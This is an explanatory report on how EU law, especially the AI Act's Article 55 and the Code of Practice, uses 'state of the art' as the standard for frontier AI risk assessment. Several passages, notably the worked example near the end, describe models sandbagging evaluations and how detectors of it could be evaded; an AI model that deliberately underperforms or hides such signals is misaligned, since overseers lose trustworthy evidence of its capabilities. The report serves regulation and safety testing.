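# State of the art as the legal yardstick for frontier AI risk assessment and mitigation

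## What does "state of the art" mean in law, and why do AI rules use it?

In law, "state of the art" means the level of development that a technology or field of practice has reached at a given time. European Union laws on medical devices, machinery, radio equipment, data protection and network security use the phrase, but Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* found no standard definition in any of them. The phrase also appears in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. Article 55 (reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*) requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them with "tools reflecting the state of the art". In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice that developers may sign to help show that they comply. It applies the same standard to further parts of their safety work.

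For most products, the best available methods are good enough to tell whether the product is safe, so a law that requires those methods also largely ensures safety. This may not hold for the most advanced AI models. A developer could run the best existing tests and still not know whether its model is safe to release.

### Frontier models and the evidence about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as helping a tenant write to a landlord and looking for faults in a bank's code. The AI Act's nearest category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", where systemic risk means large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The legislators' examples include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and models that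 copy themselves. *Frontier AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that such risks are especially hard to assess because frontier capabilities are often unprecedented. The legislators similarly acknowledged in recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market".

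Parents need no precautions against a three-year-old driving off in the family car, because she cannot reach the pedals. They could confirm this by putting her in the driver's seat and watching. Similarly, developers use model evaluations to test what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. If a model fails every test of breaking into computer networks, its developer can argue that it is incapable of that harm, whoever uses it. The argument is only as good as the tests, because a model may fail a test it has the ability to pass, just as a child who can drive may not feel like doing so.

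A mitigation lowers the risk from an AI model without removing the model's dangerous capabilities. Developers filter their models' outputs, restrict who has access, guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for claiming that a system is capable of causing serious harm, but that its developer restricts it from using that capability, nobody will modify it to get round the restriction, and nobody will steal the weights. Each part of the claim needs its own evidence.

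An alignment claim is a claim that a model will not pursue harmful ends even where it could. A developer relying on one is like the parents of a seventeen-year-old who can get at the car keys, who depend on her choosing not to take the car. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that developers will eventually have to rely on such claims, since arguments from inability and from outside control both assume that the system's capabilities lie below some threshold. The evidence gap is the period when a model is too capable for its developer to call it harmless, but nobody can yet support any other claim that it is safe. These parents at least know plenty of other teenagers, whereas the developer of the first model of its kind has much less to compare it with.

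### Why legislators leave the phrase open

A dynamic reference is a legal phrase whose content changes as technology changes, without any amendment of the law. "State of the art" is the best-known example. Lawmakers usually use such phrases because technology develops faster than legislation. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, gives this reason and adds that the measures a system needs vary so much from case to case that nobody can describe the state of the art in general and conclusive terms. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, from the think tank interface, describes a dilemma for regulators, since specific rules go out of date before anyone applies them, while vague rules leave companies unsure how to comply.

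By contrast, the AI Act also contains a specific rule. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training used more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. A developer can work out before training ends whether a model will cross that threshold, but the threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation.

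Requiring the state of the art can also be safer than setting fixed rules. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld an open-ended clause in the country's nuclear licensing law, for reasons that apply well beyond reactors. "Setting up rigid rules would be regression at the expense of safety", the judges wrote. If a 1978 statute had fixed the thickness of a containment wall, neighbours would have had only the protection that engineers knew how to give in 1978, and the operator would have had no legal reason to do better. A law that refers to the state of the art can also impose a continuing duty. Schmitz gives the example of the EU's data protection regulation, which requires companies to consider the state of the art both when they design their processing of personal data and while they carry it out, so they have to keep watching for improvements.

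State-of-the-art clauses make the law less certain, as the German judges acknowledged. They held that citizens must "tolerate some uncertainty of the law" where the alternative is impractical regulation or none. They also said that a legislator who uses an undefined term leaves administrators, and courts if someone sues, to give it content. A judge may then have to take sides in a dispute between engineers. Varied wording adds to the uncertainty. A paper from the German gas and water association, DVGW, reports that legal scholars have counted about forty forms of such clauses in German law.

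EU product law reduces the uncertainty through harmonised standards. Legislators set only "essential requirements", and European standards bodies then write detailed technical standards. A company that follows these standards is presumed to have complied with the requirements. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), the AI Act follows this pattern by requiring an "appropriate level of accuracy" from some AI systems without saying what level that is, and the standard that should address the point was still in preparation. Because such standards can take years, frontier models have a Code of Practice in the meantime. But neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures are state of the art, or how to settle competing claims, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) object in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*.

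A harsher criticism is that the phrase is empty. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) calls its meaning vague "to the point of being circular", because the Commission's draft instructions to the standards bodies left it unclear whether standards must conform to the state of the art or determine it. This criticism is strong where a standard is the only evidence of what the best methods are, but weaker where an outsider can point to a better method that already works. For that, the law must specify how well established a method has to be.

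### A duty, a defence and evidence of care

Lawyers put the phrase to three main uses. (Patent lawyers have another, in deciding whether an invention is new, which has no bearing on safety.)

Regulation requires a provider, meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, to use tools that reflect the state of the art. A supervisor can find a breach even if nobody has been harmed.

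In product liability law, the state of the art is a defence. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which Schmitz cites, a manufacturer is not liable for damage caused by a defective product if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risks defence.

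In negligence law, under which people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness, the state of the art is evidence. The precautions that others had available or were already taking help the court decide whether the developer behaved reasonably. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) describes similar reasoning in cybersecurity. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair business conduct, has been willing to argue that a company behaves unfairly if it leaves out widely used and cost-effective security measures. Those proceedings are not negligence suits, but they also depend on what a competent firm would have done, and that standard becomes more demanding as general practice improves.

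A weakness of all three uses is that they favour the developer when a field has few good methods. The duty then requires little, the manufacturer can more easily prove that nobody could have found the defect, and a court has fewer omitted precautions to hold against the developer.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds, including the figure of 10²⁵ calculations, when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Here the phrase describes how advanced the models are, whereas in Article 55 it describes how advanced the tools for testing them are. If models improve faster than testing methods, tests can reveal less about each new model than they did about the last, even if the Commission keeps its thresholds up to date and every provider uses the best tools available.

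### The German ladder

German lawyers have the most exact vocabulary for how well established a method must be. It comes from the Kalkar judgment and has three steps:

1. The generally recognised rules of technology are the methods that practitioners have tried in the field and that most of them accept.
2. The state of the art is the most advanced practice that has proved workable, whether or not most practitioners have adopted it.
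3. The state of science and technology is the latest scientific knowledge.

*Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment agency (BAFU), finds the same three types of clause in Swiss and EU law. It ranks them by how widespread the required technique is. Clauses that can require rarer techniques offer more protection.

Suppose that most workshops use bench saws with a hinged plastic guard over the blade, and that the industry's technical standard describes this guard. Two manufacturers then start selling a saw with a sensor that stops the blade when it touches skin. Hardly any workshop owns one yet. A saw with only the guard still complies with the generally recognised rules, but it may already have fallen behind the state of the art.

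Whether the sensor has become state of the art depends on a test in the official guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, which the German workplace-safety body KAN summarises in *Standardization and the state of the art*. The solution must be the most effective technical means, it must be generally available on the market, and its cost must be reasonable given the price of that type of machine and the seriousness of the harm. Because the harm here is a severed finger, the sensor could add a good deal to the machine's price and still meet the cost condition.

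Finally, suppose that a university laboratory publishes experiments with a camera that recognises a hand and stops the blade before contact. Nobody sells such a camera yet. The saw with the skin sensor still matches the state of the art, because under the guide manufacturers are not expected to adopt solutions that are still in development, but it falls short of the state of science and technology. Once somebody brings the camera to market at a sensible price, the saw with the skin sensor will in turn fall behind the state of the art, even though the saw itself has not changed.

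Two details of the ladder matter for AI. Following a written standard does not guarantee meeting the requirements of any step, because KAN reports that the German courts accept that a technical standard may lag behind even the generally recognised rules. Lawyers also define the top step differently. KAN takes it to mean what is technically feasible at present, while Schmitz reads it as requiring precautions that match the latest scientific knowledge whether or not they are feasible, so the law could require something nobody can supply.

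The EU's definitions of the state of the art for AI set different standards. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the Commission's request to the standards bodies, which describes the state of the art as "accepted as good practice" and not necessarily the latest experimental research. That is the middle step at most. The Code's glossary describes it as the "forefront" of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which is nearer the top. The 2024 paper also treats knowledge of the risks it lists as part of the state of the art, but marks some of the measures against them as experimental. So a developer may have to know about a danger that has no established remedy.

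### Methods and outcomes

All three steps of the ladder measure how good a method is, but none defines how much danger is too much. A University of Wuppertal paper, *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, argues that in workplace safety the state of the art sets a relative level of protection, based on comparing existing solutions, rather than an absolute one, such as requiring a fully closed system.

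This report distinguishes method standards, which require the developer to use the best available means, from outcome standards, which require the remaining risk to be acceptable. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* likewise lists "state-of-the-art" and "acceptable residual risk" as separate core notions of the Act.

The answers can differ in both directions. If the best saw on the market still takes a finger from one user in a hundred every year, its maker has met the method standard, but most people would say the risk is too high. An old saw with a plastic guard, used twice a year by a careful owner, fails the method standard but probably poses an acceptable risk. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* doubts that the state of the art offers any principled reason for drawing the line on risk at a particular point, since a developer can always add one more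 measure. Somebody still has to decide how much danger is tolerable, because comparing methods does not settle that question.

Legislators still have a good reason to like method standards, because an inspector can check which tests a developer ran. Checking an outcome requires a limit on the risk and a way to measure it, and for a frontier model both may be missing. Developers increasingly try to show that the outcome is acceptable by writing a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". A safety case is a claim about an outcome, and good methods are only part of the evidence for it.

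The difference between the method standard and the outcome standard seldom causes trouble with saws, because injuries can be counted and a maker who uses the best methods soon learns whether they are enough. It causes much more trouble in the evidence gap, where a developer may run the best available evaluations and get an inconclusive answer. The developer has then fully met the method standard, but neither it nor the regulator can tell whether it has met the outcome standard.

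## What do the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require to match the state of the art?

Article 55(1) of the AI Act imposes four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the phrase "state of the art" appears only in the first. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the text from the EU's Official Journal. Under point (a), a provider must evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Under point (b), the provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Points (c) and (d) require the provider to report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

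So the Act applies the state-of-the-art standard to the tools a provider uses to evaluate its model, but not to its safeguards or the risk that remains. A provider that runs the best available tests and learns that its model could shut down a regional power grid has complied with point (a). Whether it complies with point (b) depends on how it responds, but point (b) does not specify how effective the mitigation must be.

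Lawyers could dispute whether point (b) also requires providers to match the state of the art, since only point (a) uses the phrase. On a narrow reading, legislators left it out of point (b) because they meant to require something different. Article 56, on codes of practice, supports this. In the copy on ai-act-law.eu, it provides that a code's measures for managing systemic risk must be "proportionate to the risks" and must reflect their severity and probability. On a broad reading, the standard extends to mitigation because point (a) requires testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and a provider that tests with the best tools but installs a weak safeguard defeats that purpose. The narrow reading fits the words better. The purpose of the testing requires mitigation that works, but does not require the most advanced mitigation available.

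In point (a), "standardised" and "state of the art" are hard to satisfy together. A protocol becomes standardised when many people agree on it, which takes time, while the newest methods have few users. One way to reconcile the two terms is to read "reflecting the state of the art" as qualifying only the tools. A provider would then follow a settled procedure for running, repeating and documenting its tests, but keep replacing the tasks and attack techniques it uses in them. No court has ruled on this. Christoph Winter, general editor of the first scholarly commentary on these provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

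### The softer wording for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk AI systems", such as software that helps decide school admissions or AI safety components in regulated products. Under Article 8 (Springlex, *Article 8 Compliance with the requirements*, 2024), these systems must meet the Act's requirements for them, "taking into account" their purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". Under *Recital 64*, the provider's measures should also be proportionate and effective.

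This is a lower standard than the one in Article 55. A method is "generally acknowledged" only once most specialists accept it, which puts it on the lower steps of the German ladder. The standard also matches the Commission's instructions to the standards bodies, in which the state of the art is accepted good practice. And a provider can take something into account and then decide against it, whereas a provider that must act "in accordance with" a protocol has less room to do so. The maker of the school software could reasonably wait before adopting a bias test that a university published last month, but a frontier provider that learns of a better way to test for hacking ability would find it harder to justify waiting until the rest of the field accepts it.

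The difference in wording may be partly accidental. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that lawmakers introduced the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, so different people may have drafted the two articles without comparing the phrases. A court would probably still give some weight to the absence of "generally acknowledged", since the legislators used those words elsewhere in the Act.

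The duties of general-purpose providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers over them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Gardhouse and her co-authors report that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. General-purpose providers are therefore the first AI providers the EU can sanction for falling behind the state of the art, even though they work in the field where experts agree least about methods.

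The amending law of July 2026 uses the phrase in a third way. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system that is not intended to produce such material but foreseeably can is exempt if its provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and the provider can show that they prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. This combines a method standard with an outcome standard. Article 55(1)(a) has only the method standard, although the harms it covers include biological weapons.

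### What signing the Code does

The Code of Practice fills some of the gaps in Article 55, but only for providers that choose to use it. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Under Article 56, they assessed whether the Code covers the duties in the Act, not whether any particular company has complied with them.

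The Code of Practice is a guide for demonstrating compliance, but adherence to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to its statement of objectives (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial copy). Adherence therefore carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of compliance. A signatory could in principle follow every Measure and still breach Article 55. The European Commission cannot rule this out because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ*.

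Signing the Code also has a practical advantage. The European Commission has announced that, for signatories, it will "focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the code". Officials will start from the Code's list of Measures, so a signatory knows in advance what they will look for. A provider that has not signed must show compliance by "alternative adequate means", which it has to devise and defend itself. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) expects these alternatives to attract closer scrutiny. Prović is well placed to predict this as a policy officer at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, though the brief does not represent the Commission's position.

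Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the 21 are probably unaffected by the Safety and Security chapter, the part relevant here, because it applies only to models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have one.

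xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has accepted everything described in the rest of this section, but must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, objecting that the Code went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list. All three companies remain subject to Article 55 if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

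Meta's objection has some basis in how the Act and the Code use the phrase "state of the art". The Act applies it to evaluation tools, and the Code extends it to risk modelling, risk estimation and the provider's overall safety plan. A defender of the Code can reply that the Act requires every provider to assess systemic risk, and that the Code describes one good, optional way to do it. Both the objection and the reply are fair, but it remains unclear whether the Commission will accept an "alternative" that uses less advanced methods where the Act doesn't mention the state of the art.

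### Three definitions

The glossary of the Safety and Security chapter defines three terms that people often use loosely elsewhere in EU law. These definitions bind only signatories, because the Act does not define the state of the art.

- **Best practice** is whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the methods "that best assess and mitigate systemic risks".
- **State of the art** is the "forefront" of research, governance and technology in the field, which is more advanced than best practice.
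- **Appropriate** means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider may achieve that purpose through best practice, through the state of the art, or through something more innovative still.

Suppose most providers test a model's hacking ability with a fixed set of puzzles and consider this the best method, which makes it best practice. Then a university group shows that models failing the puzzles often solve them when given more time and better software. Testing with the extra time and software becomes the state of the art, even if no provider does it yet. A provider that has privately worked out how to detect the ability from the model's internal calculations, without any puzzles, has gone beyond the state of the art.

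A method is "appropriate" if it does its job, so a method from any step on this ladder can qualify. A puzzle set may be appropriate for a model that is too weak to threaten anyone, and even the most sophisticated test is inappropriate if it measures the wrong thing. But where the Code requires work that is "at least state-of-the-art", best practice is never enough, and the provider must use methods at the forefront or newer ones.

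Unlike the EU's machinery guide, the Code's glossary does not mention market availability or reasonable cost in its definition of the state of the art. Nor does it mention acceptance by providers, so outsiders can move the forefront without the industry's agreement. The glossary does not say how much evidence a new method needs before it counts as the forefront, leaving that to whoever applies the definition.

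### Where the Code requires the forefront

The chapter does not hold all of a signatory's work to the same level.

| Provision | Subject | Standard | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | The Framework, a signatory's written plan for managing systemic risk | State of the art at its creation, and at least that after updates | Must include criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable |
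| Measure 3.2 | Model evaluations | At least state of the art | Must suit the model and the risk, and include open-ended testing |
| Measure 3.3 | Risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to harm | At least state of the art | Must build on written risk scenarios |
| Measure 3.4 | Estimates of how probable and how severe the harm is | At least state of the art | May take the form of numbers or of words such as "moderate" |
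| Appendix 2.2 | Quick benchmarks for treating a model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one | At least state of the art | Scores must not exceed the earlier model's by more than a negligible margin |
| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation, the work of bringing out all that a model can do | At least state of the art | Must match the skill of likely misusers and the expected conditions of use |
| Appendix 3.3 | Techniques for checking that safeguards work | At least state of the art | Must cover attacks on the safeguards |
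| Measure 5.1 | Safety mitigations, such as output filters | Appropriate | Must be robust enough against deliberate attack |
| Measure 6.2 | Security mitigations, such as protection of the weights | Appropriate | Must meet the signatory's own Security Goal |

Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to assess a model's risks, but their safety mitigations need only be appropriate. Prović describes the Code as requiring state-of-the-art measures for safety mitigation, but Measure 5.1 does not use that term. A signatory may protect its model with a kind of output filter that has existed for years, but under Appendix 3.3 it must test the filter by attacking it with the best available techniques.

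This arrangement makes sense because testers who use an outdated method may never discover what they missed, and only a rule about methods can protect against that. A good test can show whether a safeguard works, so the safeguard's age hardly matters. But the arrangement depends on tests that are good enough to expose a bad safeguard. If the best available attacks miss a weakness that criminals later find, the signatory will have satisfied Appendix 3.3 with an ineffective filter.

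"Appropriate" can also be the harder standard to meet. The best filter anyone can build might still let through one dangerous answer in ten. It would meet a state-of-the-art standard, but Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be "appropriate" for keeping systemic risk acceptable, and this filter may not be. Measure 5.1 therefore comes closer to an outcome standard than any of the state-of-the-art provisions do. If no existing safeguard is good enough, what a signatory must do depends on the Code's separate step for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

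The duty on elicitation is the most concrete of the state-of-the-art duties because Appendix 3.2 adds two minimum levels that do not depend on anyone's view of the forefront. Testers must be at least as good at getting the model to perform as the people who might misuse it, and they must test the model under the conditions in which they expect customers to use it. For example, a signatory that plans to sell its model with a web browser and a code editor must test it with those tools. The techniques must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging).

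The Code's requirement of state-of-the-art risk estimation constrains signatories little, because Measure 3.4 allows a qualitative score and gives the single word "critical" as an example. A signatory could report that word whether it used the most advanced estimation method in the literature or a crude one, and an official would have to look at the working to tell which.

The forefront requirements also do not cover every test that a signatory runs. During development, a signatory must evaluate its model at set points, for instance whenever training computation has grown by a certain amount. Measure 1.2 exempts these "lighter-touch" evaluations from the standards of Appendix 3. The full standards apply before the model goes on the market and whenever later events require the signatory to repeat the whole assessment.

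The Code is most specific about security, where it mentions the state of the art least. Appendix 4 lists measures such as encryption of at least 256 bits and a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The attackers it must guard against include, at a minimum, teams roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to one million euros. Security engineers have long experience of such threats, so the drafters could write down what works. For evaluations, there was no comparable body of settled practice, so the drafters referred to the state of the art, which changes over time. The fixed list of security measures has to be amended when attackers improve. The drafters recommended that the Commission review the Code regularly, for example every two years, with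 emergency updates in rare cases.

### When "appropriate" means the state of the art

The first recital of the chapter makes the gap between the two standards narrower than the table suggests. In Zacherl's copy, signatories recognise that they will "often" need state-of-the-art or newer measures for their work to count as appropriate, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced.

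On a strict reading, this makes the state of the art the default for filters and locks as well as for tests, and the exception is the only way to depart from it. On a looser reading, the word "often" allows for other cases. For example, an advanced safeguard might not suit an open model that anyone can download and alter, so a simpler one would be appropriate even though the risk remains. The looser reading seems better, because the drafters would not have needed "often" if they had wanted a single exception, and because a recital is only a guide to the commitments that follow it. Still, because of the recital, a signatory that relies on an older safeguard for a dangerous model should expect to explain why the newer one was unsuitable or unnecessary.

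The exception is narrow because it applies only when a provider has "conclusively ruled out" the risk. A provider can plausibly do this for a weak model. If a model cannot answer undergraduate microbiology questions even with a great deal of help, the provider does not need a controlled laboratory trial with volunteers to show that the model will not guide an amateur to a pathogen. As models improve, simple tests can no longer rule out the risk, because a model that scores well may or may not be dangerous. No provider can use the exception in the evidence gap, where even the best methods cannot rule the risk out.

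Another recital makes the level of scrutiny proportionate to the risk, so a signatory need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. This limits how often it must assess a model but does not lower the standard of the evaluations in Measure 3.2. Apart from the separate relief for models that are "similarly safe" to an earlier one, that measure contains no exception for less dangerous models.

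### Keeping up and keeping records

Measure 1.3 of the Code requires signatories to update their Framework so that it remains at least state of the art, and to attach a log of what they changed and why. They must review the Framework at least every 12 months from the day they place the model on the market, and earlier if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. The Code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents, changes in how the company develops its models, and safeguards that have become less effective. The examples are not exhaustive, but they do not include better methods elsewhere in the field, so a signatory might argue that it can leave a new technique out of its Framework until the next annual review.

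Measure 7.6 closes much of that gap. It concerns the Model Report, in which a signatory gives the AI Office the test results for each model and explains why it regards the risk as acceptable. Signatories must update the report within a reasonable time if they have grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. One listed ground is a development that materially improves "the state of the art of model evaluation methods". The update must rest on a full new assessment under the standards that apply at that time.

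Suppose a signatory releases a model in January, after tests in which the model failed to plan an attack on a water utility. In April, researchers publish a technique that gets much better performance from similar models. The argument that the model lacks the ability is now in doubt, even though the model has not changed, so the signatory should repeat its tests with the better technique and revise its report. It need not replace its output filter unless the new results show that the filter is no longer enough. The signatory makes the initial judgement about whether the technique makes a material difference to its model, and if it decides that the technique does not, it need not repeat the tests.

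The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They are excused if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report. So if testing methods improve but the model stays the same, the six-month rule does not apply, and an update depends on the signatory noticing the improvement. If the signatory changes the model in a way that triggers an update, for example by giving it new tools, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed version.

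Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of why they chose a method, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer, if they rely on that method to show that they have followed the chapter. They need not store these justifications in one place, and may compile them when the AI Office requests them. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model's release.

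The Model Report describes how the signatory ran its evaluations, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where a comparison exists, how the scores compare with those of humans. It must also contain at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory gives its reasons for preferring one test method to another only if the AI Office requests them. A signatory that has overlooked a better method will have recorded no reason for rejecting it, so the AI Office must already know about that method to ask about it.

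## Who decides what counts as the state of the art, and by what test?

A signatory first judges whether its methods are at the forefront, and the AI Office may disagree. Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets out how to resolve the disagreement. Eder and colleagues point out that both texts also leave open when the regulator should expect more in light of new evidence.

The Code's copyright chapter does contain a test for the phrase. It obliges signatories to respect "state-of-the-art" protocols through which rightsholders can refuse to let AI companies use their work. The law firm Freshfields notes that these protocols must be technically implementable and widely adopted by rightsholders. The Safety and Security chapter could not use that test, because under its glossary a method that providers have widely adopted is only best practice.

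Outsiders also struggle to rank providers' methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) observed that organisations had taken "divergent and sometimes incompatible approaches" to risk management, which made it hard to compare how well they estimated and reduced risk. If one company measures hacking ability by the number of puzzles a model solves and another by the hours of expert work it saves, each can sincerely call its method the most advanced.

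### The Oxford and Future Society memo

In spring 2026, Eder and sixteen co-authors, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the think tank The Future Society and other organisations, proposed that the wider expert community has to validate a method before it counts as state of the art. That community includes academics, civil society and independent specialists. They argue that acceptance by providers cannot be the test, because the state of the art has to go beyond best practice. Anyone, including a provider, can advance the forefront, but the claim to have done so must be robust. Peer review, reproduction by an independent team, or a structured survey of expert judgement could each establish this.

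The glossary does not strictly require the memo's reading. It sets no level of evidence, so a literal reader could treat the newest published method as the state of the art, and any preprint with a bold claim might then bind the industry. The memo's reading seems better because it avoids that result and still prevents providers from setting their own standard.

The authors propose three criteria, which they base on precedents in EU law.

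- **Availability.** Providers must be able to adopt the measure with existing technology. Its inventor need not publish every detail, and partial disclosure may be enough where full disclosure would create a security problem or make the method less effective.
- **Proportionality.** The measure should lie on the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden", which means that no other measure gives at least as much protection for less money and effort. Where risks are high or uncertain, the authors rely on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious possible harm before science has established it. They say it justifies more demanding measures even at greater cost.
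- **Verifiability.** Independent people must be able to check the claim, so the method needs clear documentation and any experiments need reproducible results.

The memo's availability criterion is looser than the one in the EU's guide to machinery law, which expects a solution to be generally available on the market. The bench-saw camera that recognises a hand fails the machinery test because nobody sells it yet, but it might pass the memo's test if saw makers could build it themselves.

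The memo also sets out a process that begins with monitoring to find places where current measures fall short, for example because a new kind of risk has appeared. Anyone may then develop a measure to fill the gap and send the evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office assesses whether the measure meets the criteria, with help from the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts where necessary, and announces the new state of the art.

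To make this work, Eder and her co-authors want the AI Office to publish guidance on how to judge a measure's effectiveness, open secure channels for submitting evidence, and collect regular reports from leading researchers and government AI safety institutes. They want the Panel to give opinions on contested claims. They also propose a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with access to sensitive details restricted. The 2024 catalogue *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* is a forerunner, since its compilers released it into the public domain for anyone working on AI standards. Unlike the catalogue, which lists existing measures, the register would tell providers what the AI Office expects.

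### A worked example

Suppose a university group claims to have a better way of catching sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The group takes forty freely downloadable models, trains twenty to fail questions about dangerous chemistry on purpose, and makes sure the other twenty really can't answer them. It then builds a detector that reads a model's internal calculations while the model is answering. The detector flags eighteen of the twenty sandbagging models and wrongly flags two of the other twenty.

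Providers already have a rival method in fine-tuning, here a short period of further training that can bring out an ability a model has been holding back. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists it among the Code's examples of elicitation, along with extra computing time and better tools. Suppose fine-tuning exposes fourteen of the twenty sandbagging models.

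A provider can use the detector because it holds its own model's weights and can read the model's calculations, but an outside tester who can only send the model questions cannot. If the detector worked only on small models and would take a year of engineering to run on a frontier model, the AI Office could fairly call it aspirational for everyone.

Proportionality is harder to judge. The detector catches more sandbagging models than fine-tuning does, but suppose it is also more burdensome. Neither method is then better on both effectiveness and burden, so both lie on the frontier, and the criterion is not enough to choose between them. The precautionary principle favours the detector where hidden chemistry knowledge would be dangerous.

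False alarms are part of the burden. Suppose that ten out of a hundred models are sandbagging. The detector would correctly flag nine of them and wrongly flag nine of the ninety honest models. Half of its alarms would be false, and each alarm might take weeks to investigate. A clean result would be more useful, because only one of the eighty-two models that passed would be sandbagging.

If a second laboratory repeats the experiment on the same forty models and gets the same result, it verifies only how the detector performs on models that researchers trained to sandbag. Nobody knows in advance whether a new frontier model is sandbagging, so nobody can check the detector's result on the model that matters most. If that model sandbags in a different way, the figure of one in eighty-two no longer applies.

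The AI Office could sensibly add the detector to its register as a test to run alongside fine-tuning, and record that the evidence comes only from models trained to sandbag. The criteria would have helped it decide which methods a provider should use, but not whether a clean result is strong enough evidence to release a model.

### Objections to the memo's approach

A provider could object that it cannot plan around a standard that a new research result may change at any time. A register would largely answer this objection, especially if each entry gave a date from which the AI Office expected compliance. But it would also let officials add what are in practice new duties without the agreement of the legislators or the Code's drafters. Providers might find it difficult to challenge an entry, because EU courts generally review only acts with binding legal effects, and the AI Office could describe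 an entry as mere information. A provider might have to wait to sue until the Commission took a decision against it. Consulting providers before adding an entry, and publishing the reasons for it, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

A detector is easier to defeat when everyone understands how it works, which is a reason to keep its method secret. A careless developer could, even by accident, train its models in ways that hide the signals the detector relies on. The memo proposes partial disclosure and restricted access to the register, but the fewer people who can see a method, the fewer can check it. An official laboratory could repeat the experiment in private, but everyone else would have to trust its report. Another option is to let outsiders check the method on site. Hungary has proposed involving outside evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced AI, according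 to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

The cost objection is about missing information as well as money. Proportionality requires an estimate of how much protection a measure gives, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". The precautionary principle only partly answers this objection, because it justifies acting while the danger is uncertain but gives much less reason to buy an expensive remedy when nobody knows whether it works. The AI Office should therefore ask for some measured benefit, even an imperfect one like the detector's result on the forty models, before it demands heavy spending.

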